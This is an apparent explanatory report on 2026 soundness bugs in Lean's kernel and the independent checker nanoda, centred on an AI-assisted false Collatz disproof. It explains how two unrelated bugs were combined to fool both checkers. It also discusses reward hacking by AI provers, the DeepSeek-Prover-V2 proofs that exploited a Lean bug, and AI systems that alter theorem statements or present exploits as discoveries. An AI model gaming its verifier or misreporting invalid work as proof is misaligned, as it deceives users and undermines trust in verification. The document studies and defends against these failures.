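The claim is harder to assess for nested types in general because their theory is incomplete. When Gadgil asked in 2023 where to find the rules for their recursors, Carneiro answered that they were undocumented and that the best precise source was probably his own lean4lean code. In the 2024 paper, he added that his earlier proof of Lean's soundness no longer applied directly to Lean 4. Nested types were one reason, although later work by others had covered some of the changes. He had also not yet defined, in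 a form suitable for proofs, what the kernel should generate from an inductive definition.

Researchers were still working on the rules in 2026. *Nested Inductive Types for Rocq and Lean*, a talk given that January, argued that neither Lean nor Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, supports these types adequately. It proposed a new condition for which nested definitions to allow and a way to generate more useful recursors.

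This doesn't affect de Moura's diagnosis of the July bug, since any reasonable theory of nested types would require their arguments to be well typed. But it means there is no agreed standard for judging whether the kernel handles some unusual definitions correctly. Adjedj found one such definition while Lean's developers were fixing the bug.

### The two repairs

The first repair, #14577, went into Lean 4.32.2 on 28 July. It makes the kernel type-check the arguments that the translation drops. In the `Chain` example, the kernel now checks `Labelled Chain "hello"` as well as the auxiliary type that replaces it, and rejects the definition.

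Of the 19 programs in the Arena's results for the Collatz exploit, 15 rejected it, including the repaired kernel. The two that accepted it were Lean 4.28.0, which predates the fix, and a program that parses the file but checks nothing. Of the remaining two, one crashed and the other gave no verdict.

Adjedj's example, which he posted in the discussion of #14577, gets past this check because every argument in it is well typed. Lean's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"* gives the constructor:

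```
E.mk : (w : W) → L (E ⟨false⟩) → E w
```

E takes a parameter of type W, and `⟨false⟩` is a valid value of that type. A parameter is supposed to stay the same throughout a definition, but the constructor produces an `E w` and mentions `E ⟨false⟩` inside the container L. The kernel already enforced this rule for occurrences outside a container. It did not enforce it inside L because L has a phantom parameter, so `E ⟨false⟩` disappeared from the auxiliary type, just as the argument in the Collatz exploit had.

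No one is known to have derived `False` from Adjedj's definition. L stores no value of type `E ⟨false⟩`, so the recursor never handles one, and `E w` has exactly one value for every w. If L did store such a value, the occurrence would remain in the auxiliary type and the kernel would reject it there. The Arena therefore lets a checker accept or reject the definition and does not count the result for or against the checker. The manual is stricter and requires every occurrence of a type in its constructors to have exactly the same parameters.

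Lean's developers resolved the issue in the official kernel with #14582, which de Moura announced as a follow-up in his postmortem. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), published on 21 August, the kernel now rejects a definition if the new type occurs in it with anything other than its own parameters. The release note also mentions that such an occurrence could be inside an expression that disappears when the kernel simplifies it. For example, if a function always returns the type of natural numbers, applying it to `E ⟨false⟩` gives an expression that simplifies to that type, and `E ⟨false⟩` disappears.

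The change goes further than closing the hole that Kumar's proof used, because it excludes a whole class of definitions without waiting for someone to find a harmful one. It also makes the official kernel stricter than the main external checkers. In the Arena's results, nanoda and lean4lean both accept Adjedj's definition, so a disagreement between the programs on this point does not mean that any of them has accepted a false theorem.

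## Why an independent checker also accepted the proof

Nanoda did check the argument that Lean's kernel skipped. A week-old version still accepted the Collatz proof because the expression in that argument exploited a separate bug in nanoda.

### Nanoda and lean4lean

Lean 3 had several external checkers, and nobody reported a soundness bug in its kernel during its release history. Carneiro writes that Lean 4's new kernel features, added largely for speed, introduced some soundness bugs, and that the redesign made the old checkers unusable. He wrote lean4lean, the first complete checker for Lean 4 apart from the official kernel, partly to fill this gap.

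Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in Rust, with support from the Lean FRO, and announced it in a forum thread in January 2024 (Lean community, 2024). Kim Morrison replied that mathlib's automatic tests should ideally run several checkers, including nanoda. Bailey also wrote *Type Checking in Lean 4*, partly to help others build checkers.

Independent checkers read a proof from an export file and check it declaration by declaration. A checker can also print the theorems in readable form, so a user could see if the exporter had written out the wrong one. For this reason, *Type Checking in Lean 4* doesn't count the exporter among the things a user must trust.

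Comparator automates most of this. According to the Lean Language Reference, comparator builds a submission inside a sandbox, exports the proof, and then checks the exported file outside the sandbox with Lean's kernel, an external checker, or both. Nanoda is optional, and the sample configuration in comparator's instructions on Reservoir, Lean's package index, sets `enable_nanoda` to `false`, so anyone who copied the sample would have run only the official kernel.

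### The type name in a projection

A structure is a data type that bundles several fields:

```
structure Point where
  x : Nat
  y : Nat
```

A projection takes one field out. In the kernel's language it has three parts: the name of the structure, the number of the field (counting from 0), and the value to read from. If p is a `Point`, its x-coordinate is

```
proj Point 0 p
```

The name `Point` is redundant here because the checker can infer the type of p. In a well-typed proof, the name always matches that type. A checker that never compares them will therefore give correct answers on ordinary files, including all of mathlib, and its author may never notice that the comparison is missing. According to de Moura, nanoda lacked this check on the type name in a projection.

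Malicious files can contain a mismatch. Take the `Certificate` structure from the previous section, whose only field holds a proof of some statement P, and apply its projection to a point:

```
proj Certificate 0 p
```

This expression is a proof of P according to its name, but field 0 of p is a number. A checker has to reject it, because otherwise one part of the program may use the name while another uses the type of p, and the program can then treat the same expression as both a proof of P and a number.

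Lean's own kernel also ignored the name when it compared two projections for equality. The Lean Language Reference lists a change in version 4.33.0 that makes the kernel compare the names as well. The developers describe this change as hardening, not as a fix for a soundness bug.

### How the two bugs fit together

The data type E in the exploit has a constructor containing `L (E w) b`, where b is the phantom argument that Lean's kernel never checked. Lean's test gives b as

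```
C.0 (C.0 w)
```

Here `C.0` means field 0 of the structure C. But w belongs to an unrelated structure, W, so the inner projection has the wrong name.

Kumar's proof had to pass both Lean's kernel and nanoda. Lean's kernel did not check b, so many kinds of type error there would have passed it. Nanoda did check b and would have caught most of them, but it missed the mismatched projection. Lean's kernel rejects such a projection when it checks it, so the proof had to put the projection in the phantom argument.

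| Program | Checks the argument b | Verifies the name in a projection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel before 4.32.2 | no | yes | accepts |
| nanoda before its July fix | yes | no | accepts |
| Lean's kernel from 4.32.2 | yes | yes | rejects |
| nanoda after its July fix | yes | yes | rejects |

These two bugs were unusually easy to combine because Lean's bug made the kernel overlook any expression in a certain place, so the ill-typed expression that exploited nanoda's bug could go there. If each bug had required its own particular expression in the same place, exploiting both in one proof might have been impossible.

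Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, and the fix was out by about 21 July, a week before Gopinathan reported Lean's bug.

The official advice on malicious proofs had not allowed for such a combination of bugs. The Lean Language Reference states that a check with comparator still relies on the assumption that no implementation bug affects all the checkers. That assumption held for Lean's kernel and nanoda, since neither had the other's bug, but Kumar's proof still passed both. Users need the stronger assumption that no invalid proof can get past every checker, whether through one bug or several. Lean's developers acknowledged the problem in the release note for Lean 4.32.2.

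### Why lean4lean had Lean's bug

Running lean4lean as a third checker would not have helped, because it had the same bug as Lean's kernel. De Moura explains that lean4lean's code for inductive types was translated from the official code into another programming language, so it was missing the same check.

Carneiro deliberately modeled lean4lean on the official kernel, and he describes it in his paper as "a close mirror of the C++ code." He also reports that most of the bugs and oddities he found while working on it were present in both programs. He saw the similarity as an advantage because he wanted to prove lean4lean correct, and a proof about a close copy would also be strong evidence that the original was correct. However, the similarity made lean4lean poorly suited to catching the original's mistakes.

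The two programs also share some code, because Lean4lean imports its data structure for expressions from Lean, and the C++ kernel uses the same one. Each expression carries a 64-bit number, and 20 of its bits record whether the expression contains variables that nothing inside it defines. Carneiro found that extremely deep nesting could overflow those 20 bits. Lean printed an error message but continued with the value 0, which means that there are no such variables, so the kernel could treat an expression that depended on a variable as a constant. A related overflow made it possible to derive a contradiction.

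Carneiro discovered the problem when he tried and failed to prove that a function was correct. Comparing the results of lean4lean and the official kernel would not have reliably revealed it, because both used the same faulty record. Lean's developers have since fixed the exploitable bug.

Lean4lean differs from the official kernel in places. Both use built-in arithmetic to add natural numbers faster, but only lean4lean first checks that the definition called `Nat.add` behaves like addition. It can therefore catch some bad files that the official kernel accepts, although exploiting this difference would require replacing Lean's most basic library, which the developers do not support.

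Slides from Lean (2026), dated 4 June, list four kernels by name, including lean4lean, and argue that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. But lean4lean was not independent in this sense for inductive types. The number of available checkers can therefore be a misleading measure of the protection they offer. The Arena's results for the Collatz exploit cover 19 programs, but several are versions of the official kernel, and some of the others, such as "still-nanoda" and "sokonanoda", appear from their names to derive from nanoda.

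### When error rates multiply

The case for a second checker often rests on a simple calculation. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that checkers A and B each miss 1 invalid proof in 1,000, and that their misses are random and unrelated. The chance that both miss the same proof is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Out of a million invalid proofs, A would accept about 1,000, and B would reject all but one of those.

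The calculation assumes that B is no more likely to miss an invalid proof when A has already missed it. Shared code breaks this assumption. If A misses 1,000 of every million invalid proofs, and half of those misses come from code that B's author copied, B will miss those 500 too. Both checkers will then accept about 500 of every million invalid proofs, instead of about one in a million.

The assumption can also fail when the checkers share no code, because some parts of a task are harder than others. Suppose that 10,000 of the million invalid proofs involve a difficult feature of the logic, and that each checker misses one in ten of these at random but catches the rest of the million. Each still misses about 1,000 proofs, or 1 in 1,000, but about 100 proofs now get past both.

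| Invented case, with 1,000,000 invalid proofs | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses are unrelated | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 1 |
| Half the misses come from shared code | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 500 |
| All the misses fall among 10,000 hard proofs | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 100 |

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee gave a general version of the argument about difficulty in 1985. Let θ(x) be the probability that a separately written program fails on input x. The probability that two such programs both fail on a random input is the average of θ(x)², and

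average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If some inputs are harder than others, the variance is positive, and two programs fail together more often than the simple product predicts, even if their authors never communicate. Nested inductive types are a plausible example of a difficult feature in Lean, since in 2024 Breitner named the closely related mutual types as a likely place for a soundness bug.

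Deliberate search is a bigger problem for the calculation. Lean and nanoda are both public, so someone who wants to fool them can test candidate proofs privately and publish only one that passes, instead of submitting one at random. Even if a random attempt had only a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of success, a million attempts would give a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

An attacker can also look for the two bugs separately. With the same invented numbers, it takes an average of 1,000 attempts to find a proof that A wrongly accepts and another 1,000 to find one that B wrongly accepts. If a single proof can exploit both bugs, the attacker needs about 2,000 attempts instead of a million, plus the work of combining the two exploits. The Collatz proof shows that this can be done in practice. A notice on Openwall (2026), a computer security site, quotes de Moura as saying that AIs are "really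 good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels", which suggests that he expects this kind of search to become common.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 1986) reports the classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Engineers had proposed running several versions of a critical program and taking a majority vote, and some estimates of how reliable this would be were made by multiplying the versions' error rates.

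Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities separately write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program decided, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, while independent failures would have produced only about 130 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Some of the students had made the same mistake. For example, several compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers.

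Supporters of multiversion programming objected that the students had not followed a disciplined enough development process, and that better testing would have removed many of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had never claimed that using several versions was useless. Their data support this position. Les Hatton calculated from them in 1997 that a majority vote among three versions would be about 45 times as reliable as a single version, while independence would have predicted an improvement of more than 800 times.

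Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson also examined the individual faults and concluded in 1990 that using different programming languages would probably not have prevented many of the shared failures. People often mention that nanoda is written in Rust and Lean's official kernel in C++. A different language protects against some mistakes, such as memory errors, but a programmer who misunderstands a rule about inductive types can make the same mistake in either language.

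The experiment applies only partly to the Collatz case. Its inputs were random, and many of the joint failures came from similar mistakes. In the Collatz case, the bugs in Lean and nanoda were unrelated, and a person or an AI model built an input to exploit both. The experiment is better evidence about the risk that two checkers will both accept an honest but mistaken proof. Even for such proofs, Lean users are better off than engineers who rely on a majority vote, because they can require every checker to accept a proof and investigate any disagreement.

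### Are current versions enough?

De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the exploit needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep both programs up to date. His first point is right if "works" means that a second checker makes an attack harder. Nanoda also caught the other kernel bugs that an AI-assisted search at OpenAI found soon afterwards. A later bug shows why the second program's checks must be independent. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, affected kernels derived the same faulty recursor again when they rechecked an exported proof, while kernels that used an independent method to construct the recursor rejected it.

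Updating is sound advice, but it protects only against bugs that somebody has already reported and fixed. Shortly before the nanoda fix, the newest version of each program still had its bug. If Kumar's proof had appeared then, a user with up-to-date copies of both would have accepted it. Updating nanoda helped in July only because Chen had already found its bug.

Acceptance by two checkers is therefore best treated as provisional when the proof comes from an untrusted source. Rechecking is quick once the proof has been exported. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, nanoda took 16 minutes to check mathlib and less than three milliseconds to reject the Collatz exploit. It gave no wrong verdict on any test with a required answer, though it declined two valid files. Many of those tests exist because somebody found and recorded a bug, so a perfect score is only weak evidence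 that a checker has no undiscovered bugs.

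## What part the AI played

De Moura writes that Kumar's repository was "produced with AI assistance". He does not name the model, quote a prompt or describe a transcript. Lean's release note of 28 July credits Kumar with discovering the bug and does not mention AI. Paulson also presents the proof as Kumar's alone.

The release note's omission of the model's name is a little surprising, because in the release note of 22 July Lean's developers had credited the previous kernel bug to Patrick Hulin "with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol". They may not have known which model Kumar had used when they published the repair, on the same day as Gopinathan's report.

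The published accounts leave out which model Kumar used, what he asked it to do, how closely he steered it, and whether it told him that it was exploiting a bug, so "AI assistance" could describe very different events. Kumar could have found the missing check himself and used a model to write the code. He could have told a model to look for a way past Lean's kernel and picked a famous theorem afterwards. Or he could have asked for a disproof of Collatz and received an exploit instead.

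The proof exploits two separate bugs, which a model would not have done by simply making a mistake in an argument about halving and tripling. Somebody, or some program, was trying to get past the checkers and probably tested candidate proofs against them. It is unclear from the code whether that aim came from Kumar or from the model.

Kumar told de Moura that he could not rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. The model probably contributed at least the part of the exploit that fooled nanoda, because if Kumar had designed that part himself, it would hardly matter what the model had read.

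### Two bugs within days

Kumar's proof appeared days after the fix for the nanoda bug that Jeremy Chen had reported. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though with the reservation about what the model had seen. Joachim Breitner offered de Moura another explanation, that strong models able to find the bug had become available.

If the model had read Chen's report, it almost certainly did so while working on the proof. A language model learns from text collected before a cut-off date, usually months before its release, so a report from mid-July is very unlikely to have been in the training data of a model in use on 25 July. The model would have needed web access, or a copy of nanoda's code that included the discussion or the fix. A log of the session would show either one.

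The proof passed only an outdated version of nanoda, which is weak evidence against this explanation. A model that had read about the bug would probably also have read about the fix, while a model that found the bug by testing proofs against a copy downloaded earlier would not have come across the fix that way. The evidence is weak because a model asked to get a proof past the copy it was given didn't need one that would pass newer versions.

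Breitner's hypothesis makes the coincidence less surprising without any leak. Suppose two people find the same bug independently, each at a random time during the 100 weeks for which the code has been public. (The numbers are invented.) The chance that they find it within a week of each other is

1 − (99/100)² ≈ 2 percent

Now suppose that neither could have found it without a new kind of model, which has been available for only four weeks. The chance becomes

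1 − (3/4)² ≈ 44 percent

This reasoning applies to the nanoda bug only if Chen also had help from such a model, and de Moura does not say whether Chen did.

The hypothesis also predicts that people with no connection to Kumar would find similar bugs at about the same time. Hulin did, and his bug was fixed three days before Kumar's repository appeared. Soon afterwards, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI found several more mistakes in the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. His results are weaker evidence about the timing, because he was helping Lean's developers respond to the Collatz bug and the dates mostly reflect when he started looking. They suggest that models available that summer could find such mistakes. Testing whether earlier models could have found them too would require giving those models the same code and the same amount of time.

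| Explanation | Log of Kumar's session | Same model without web access | Older models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model had seen the nanoda report | contains the report or the fix | might miss the nanoda bug | no clear prediction |
| Independent discovery, close together by chance | contains neither | can find both bugs | can find them about as easily |
| Independent discovery, made possible by new models | contains neither | can find both bugs | mostly fail |

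A transcript could therefore confirm or exclude a leak, but it could not tell Breitner's explanation from plain chance.

The leak also explains only half of what happened, because Chen's report concerned nanoda and nobody had publicly reported the missing check in Lean's kernel before 28 July. Even a model that had read everything about nanoda would have needed another source for the kernel bug, so either the model or Kumar found it. If the model found it, Breitner's hypothesis is the more plausible explanation for that half. The release note credits Kumar, so he may have found it instead.

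### Why a prover may learn to exploit its checker

Reward hacking is when a system passes the test it is scored on without achieving the test's purpose. For a prover, the test is whether Lean accepts the proof, and the purpose is to produce a valid proof of the theorem.

Developers often train provers by reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a proof, Lean accepts or rejects each one, and the training makes the model more likely to write attempts like those that Lean accepted. Let p be the chance that an attempt is a valid proof, and q the chance that it gets accepted through a bug. Among the attempts that earn a reward, the share of exploits is

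q / (p + q)

Suppose one attempt in 10,000 happens to hit a bug. On an easy theorem, where one attempt in five is a valid proof, 10,000 attempts give 2,000 valid proofs and one exploit, so the exploit barely affects training. On a theorem far beyond the model's ability, where one attempt in a million is valid, about 99 percent of the rewarded attempts are exploits. If the statement is false, no attempt can be valid, so every rewarded attempt is an exploit.

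A model that has learned to prove `False` on impossible problems can then use the same method on easy ones. The method works on every statement, whereas a valid proof of one theorem may help little with the next. The model doesn't have to understand the bug or intend to cheat. Developers can't simply leave out the false statements, because nobody knows which open conjectures are false.

Collatz is an extreme case of the problem. If the conjecture is true, as most mathematicians expect, no valid disproof exists, so a model told to produce one that Lean accepts can only give up or exploit a bug. A user who lets a model keep trying until Lean accepts something creates similar pressure, even without any training.

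Money has a similar effect on people. In a Lean forum discussion about how to judge claimed proofs of famous conjectures (Rute 2025, *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*), Niels Voss compiled a dated list of earlier discussions about trusting Lean proofs. In November 2024, someone proposed automatic rewards for Lean proofs, and Mario Carneiro objected that this would encourage people to find and abuse exploits in a system not designed for the purpose. In the same month, another forum member was building a site where users could submit problems and have a machine check the solutions, and people found ways to exploit it.

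### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and other cases

The best-known earlier case with an AI prover involves DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to Voss's summary in the discussion that Rute started, Wang Jingting noticed on 30 April 2025 that some proofs in DeepSeek's paper were invalid. They depended on a bug in Lean 4.9.0, released in July 2024. When one of Lean's search tactics failed to find a proof, Lean could in some cases fill the gap with `sorry` without warning, so the model's output looked like a finished proof although a step was missing.

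Voss doesn't say how many proofs were affected, so the case can't show how much the bug improved DeepSeek's results. He recalls that Lean 4.13.0 had already removed the bug by accident. If he is right, DeepSeek would have avoided the problem by using a newer version of Lean, much as a newer version of nanoda would have rejected the Collatz proof.

The DeepSeek exploit was far simpler than the one in Kumar's repository. The kernel was not at fault, and `#print axioms` would have exposed the gap. The model also did not need to identify a bug. Calling a search tactic is normal in a Lean proof, and if Lean reports success when the tactic fails, reinforcement learning will reward the model for calling it. The Collatz exploit did not show up in `#print axioms` and had to get past two separately written checkers.

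Lean users quickly saw the DeepSeek case as a warning about training. On 6 May 2025, Rute asked for a standard checker supported by Lean's developers, a request that Voss thinks may have led to comparator. Four days later, forum members began discussing how to make proof checking more robust in reinforcement learning, because models would find exploits in Lean and "reward-hack". The DeepSeek case supports that concern, but it was not a controlled experiment. Measuring the effect of training would require comparing how often the model used the faulty tactic before and after training, then repeating the comparison with a version of Lean that reported the failure correctly.

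A proof can use a risky tool without exploiting it, but it can take an expert to tell. In July 2025 the AI company Harmonic published Lean solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems, some of which used `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and trusts the result. People had already used weaknesses in this tactic to prove `False`. Kim Morrison checked Harmonic's uses of it by hand and judged them fine, though "a bit scary" because they produced runtime errors.

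In December 2025, Rute wrote that an AI might make a bad proof look believable in several ways, from placing inconsistent assumptions before the theorem to exploiting "a true soundness bug in Lean". He thought such cases had been rare until then. Kumar's repository, which appeared seven months later, contained an exploit of a soundness bug.

An AI system can also pass Lean's test without exploiting a bug, by changing what it proves. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examine AI systems that translate written proofs into Lean. If success only requires that Lean accept the result without `sorry` or extra axioms, an AI can alter the meaning of the text until it passes. They argue that OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, has this problem because the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. If the Lean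 statement is the right one, a different but valid proof still establishes the theorem, but it does not show that the written argument is correct.

Such mismatches can have ordinary causes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, looks at 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, and the post suggests that the company released the work before some of the formalizations were complete. Calling this reward hacking would require evidence that the model replaced the statement it was asked to prove with an easier one.

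### Whether Kumar's model cheated

The same exploit can be successful security research or an instance of reward hacking, depending on what the model was asked to do. If Kumar asked a model to find a false proof that Lean and nanoda would both accept, the model did what he asked. Hulin used a model to find a kernel bug and reported it as a bug. In September, the security company Trail of Bits used another famous theorem to demonstrate a Lean bug in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), and told readers at once that it was a bug.

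If Kumar asked for a real disproof and the model returned an exploit, the result passed the test but wasn't what he wanted. It would then matter a great deal whether the model's output disclosed that the proof depended on a kernel bug. With that disclosure, the model would still have failed at the task, but Kumar would have known that the disproof wasn't real. If the output instead presented the exploit as a mathematical discovery, it would also have misled him.

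In the December 2025 forum discussion, the mathematician Timothy Chow described an adversary that fits this second possibility: an AI model that has no malicious intent but is good at smooth talking and at finding subtle bugs. A user of such a model may be as surprised as anyone else when the proof turns out to be invalid. Chow contrasted this adversary with a government that has nearly unlimited resources and is trying to pass off an insecure cryptographic design.

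Kumar's background and the reported link to his company's publicity suggest that he asked for an exploit, or at least knew that he had one. If so, the Collatz proof is good evidence that a person with a capable model can defeat two proof checkers at once, but not an example of a model cheating on its own initiative. The DeepSeek proofs are better evidence of that kind of cheating, even though the bug they exploited was much cruder. Kumar's first prompt and the model's final message to him would probably settle whether the model cheated on its own initiative in the Collatz case.

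## Other proof-checker bugs found with AI in 2026

Other people besides Kumar also found proof-checker bugs with AI models in 2026, and most of them were open about what they were looking for. They began searching months before the Collatz disproof and found several more bugs after it, including one that made both Lean's kernel and nanoda accept a false proof.

### Two searches in the spring

In March the computer scientist Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, with tips from experts, to look for proofs of `False` in Rocq and in the checkers for Lean. Stérin reported seven in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel.

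The model did not get equal hints for every system, and a model that knows where to look will find more bugs. The counts therefore partly reflect the hints, and they don't show that Lean's kernel was sounder than Rocq's.

The count of zero bugs for Lean's kernel was also misleading. Lean 4.28.0, released early in the year, accepts the Collatz exploit, so Stérin's model almost certainly searched a kernel that lacked the same check and did not find the bug. This fits Breitner's suggestion that stronger models made the July discoveries possible, although a longer search or a better hint might have been enough for Stérin's model to find it.

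In April, Kiran Gopinathan, who later reduced Kumar's proof to a proof of `False`, described a different kind of search in *Who watches the watchers*, on the blog kirancodes. Gopinathan had Claude look for bugs in lean-zip, a compression library written in Lean with proofs about its code. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up early on code it knew was verified. Overnight, Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed other software huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail. The fuzzers made about 106 million attempts.

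The search found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in a part of the program that had no specification, and it let a malicious file stop the program from working. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. The kernel also depends on that runtime, and in August a different runtime bug led to a proof of `False`.

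### Hulin's leftover assumption

Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a bug involving free variables, which Lean 4.32.1 fixed on 22 July. A proof of "if P, then Q" assumes P and derives Q. While checking such a proof, the kernel uses a free variable as a temporary name for the assumed proof of P. The name must not remain in the finished declaration, because the result would then depend on an unproved assumption. If P is `False`, the leftover name would serve as a proof of `False`.

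Lean's kernel already rejected definitions and theorems that contained free variables. According to the Lean Language Reference, the kernel lacked the same check for opaque declarations, whose values it checks once and then hides from later computations. The bug did not affect comparator.

### Selsam's first search

De Moura's postmortem lists six changes that Lean's developers had made by 1 August as a result of Daniel Selsam's search with OpenAI's cybersecurity model. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0 classify three of them as fixes for soundness bugs and a fourth as a fix for a possible soundness bug. The other two closed gaps that nobody is known to have exploited.

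The most serious of the three soundness bugs concerned universe levels. Lean sorts types into levels, with propositions at level 0, ordinary data types such as the natural numbers at level 1, and larger types above them. A definition can leave its level open and give a formula for it. One operation in these formulas is

imax(u, v) = 0 if v = 0, and max(u, v) otherwise

A type at level imax(1, v) is a proposition if v is 0 and a data type otherwise. The kernel did not detect that some level formulas can equal 0.

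Mistaking a proposition for data is dangerous because Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal, a rule called proof irrelevance. Consider a proposition with two constructors:

```
inductive Side : Prop where
  | left : Side
  | right : Side
```

Both constructors prove `Side`, so `left` and `right` are equal. Lean therefore gives `Side` a restricted recursor, which can produce proofs but not data. If the kernel treated `Side` as a data type, it would generate the ordinary recursor, and one could define a function F with F(left) = 0 and F(right) = 1. Since `left` equals `right`, this would give 0 = 1, which implies `False`.

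The universe-level bug survived export, so a proof that exploited it could pass comparator unless the user had also switched on an external checker.

Selsam's other two soundness bugs did not affect comparator. One let a metaprogram give a declaration a name like `_nested.List_1`, which the kernel could then confuse with its temporary copy of a container. The kernel now rejects such names. The other bug was in Lean's module system, which controls how much of a file is visible to the files that import it.

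De Moura reported that nanoda had caught every bug Selsam had found up to then by rejecting the bad proofs. Two days earlier, Paulson had written that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had let through. Selsam's bugs only partly answer him, because an AI found them and Paulson was asking for a bug revealed by a checker's rejection. The difference hardly matters to someone who receives a proof from a stranger, because running nanoda would have given a warning either way.

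### Three more routes to `False` in August

Lean 4.33.1, released on 21 August, fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of `False`. According to the release notes for version 4.34.0 (Lean, 2026), Selsam and OpenAI's internal models found all three. The notes add that triggering each bug requires a deliberately constructed input, so people who only compile their own code were at little risk.

The kernel constantly checks whether two expressions compute to the same thing, as `2 + 2` and `4` do. No program can settle every such question in Lean's logic, so the kernel's equality test sometimes rejects expressions that are equal. It is designed never to accept expressions that are not.

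To save time, the kernel remembered its positive answers by putting equal expressions into groups. This made its answers depend on the order of the questions. Suppose that the test can't see directly that v₀ equals v₂, but can see that each of them equals v₁:

1. Does v₀ equal v₂? No.
2. Does v₀ equal v₁? Yes, so they go into one group.
3. Does v₁ equal v₂? Yes, so v₂ joins the group.
4. Does v₀ equal v₂? Yes, because they are now in the same group.

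The last answer is mathematically right, but the kernel could get both answers while building a single recursor, and so produce a type and a computation rule that did not match. For example, the rule for induction on the natural numbers is `F (succ n) = s n (F n)`, where `F n` is the proof for n. If the rule leaves out `F n`, it gives only `s n`, which proves that the statement holds for n + 1 if it holds for n. The kernel would accept this as a proof that the statement holds for n + 1 without that condition. Being able to drop the condition in this way brings someone close to a proof of `False`, because "if `False`, then `False`" is trivially true.

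According to the Lean Language Reference, an OpenAI agent wrote two exploits for this bug after Selsam had reported it, and nanoda caught both. The bug persisted after export. The repaired kernel stores results only for the exact pair of expressions it compared.

Lean does not allow the prime to be extracted from a proof that some prime number is less than 10. One proof may use 2 and another 3, but proof irrelevance makes the two proofs equal, so extracting the prime would give 2 = 3. The kernel therefore tests whether a structure is a proposition before it allows a projection. If it is, the kernel allows only projections of fields that are themselves proofs.

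To run this test, the kernel inferred the expression's type, simplified it, and checked whether the result was literally the type of propositions. An attacker could construct an expression for which the simplification got stuck. The kernel should have rejected that expression as malformed, but it treated it as a non-proposition and skipped the restriction on projections. The attacker could then read data out of a proof and derive `False`.

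Nanoda also accepted the false proof. In one respect this was worse than the Collatz case, which took two unrelated bugs and an outdated copy of nanoda, because a single trick apparently worked on both the official kernel and nanoda. Comparator would not have stopped the proof even with nanoda switched on. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean did not have this bug, although in July it had shared the official kernel's mistake while nanoda had not.

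The developers had to make a second change to finish correcting the test. The kernel's code for inductive types contained its own copy of the faulty version, despite a comment there that the code should use the shared test.

Lean's runtime counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The counter has 32 bits, so someone who created enough references could overflow it. The runtime might then free an object that the kernel was still using, and other data could take its place. An attacker who controlled that data could use the fault to prove `False`.

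The attack needed a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. A signed 32-bit counter overflows at 2³¹, and 2³¹ references of 8 bytes each take up about 17.2 gigabytes, which would explain the figure. The fix freezes a counter when it reaches its limit, so the object stays in memory permanently. Nanoda was unaffected because it does not use Lean's runtime, but Lean4lean lacked that protection because it is written in Lean.

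The same release also began requiring version 6.3.0 or later of GMP, a widely used library that Lean's kernel uses to calculate with very large whole numbers. Earlier versions have bugs that can produce wrong results in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had used version 6.1.2. A wrong result from GMP could lead the kernel to accept a false theorem even if the kernel's own code had no mistakes.

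### A contradiction in string slicing

In September, Trail of Bits published a short, invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that relied on a bug, not long after Anthropic had announced a genuine formalization of 13 million lines. Trail of Bits had found the bug while experimenting with a new code review method using GPT-5.6. The bug was in a function that cuts a piece out of a string, and it did not affect the kernel.

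Many Lean functions have both a definition in Lean's logic, which the kernel can compute with, and compiled code, which runs much faster. The two have to give the same results, but for this function they did not. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, the logical definition gave the empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole original string. A user could therefore prove that the piece was empty by ordinary evaluation, and that it was not empty by using `native_decide`, a tactic that relies on compiled code.

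Lean's editor showed blue check marks beside the result, but `#print axioms` listed an extra axiom with `native_decide` in its name. Comparator would reject the proof if the user permitted only the three standard axioms.

A Lean developer opened a fix for the function's memory problem about 90 minutes after the report, and the team merged it within roughly three hours of the report. The mismatch between the two forms took five days to fix. Both fixes are in Lean 4.34.0.

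### The record up to December

The table gives the date of the report, the repair or the publication. The comparator column applies to runs of comparator with Lean's official kernel alone.

| Date in 2026 | Finder | Model | Part affected | Past comparator? | Caught by nanoda? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
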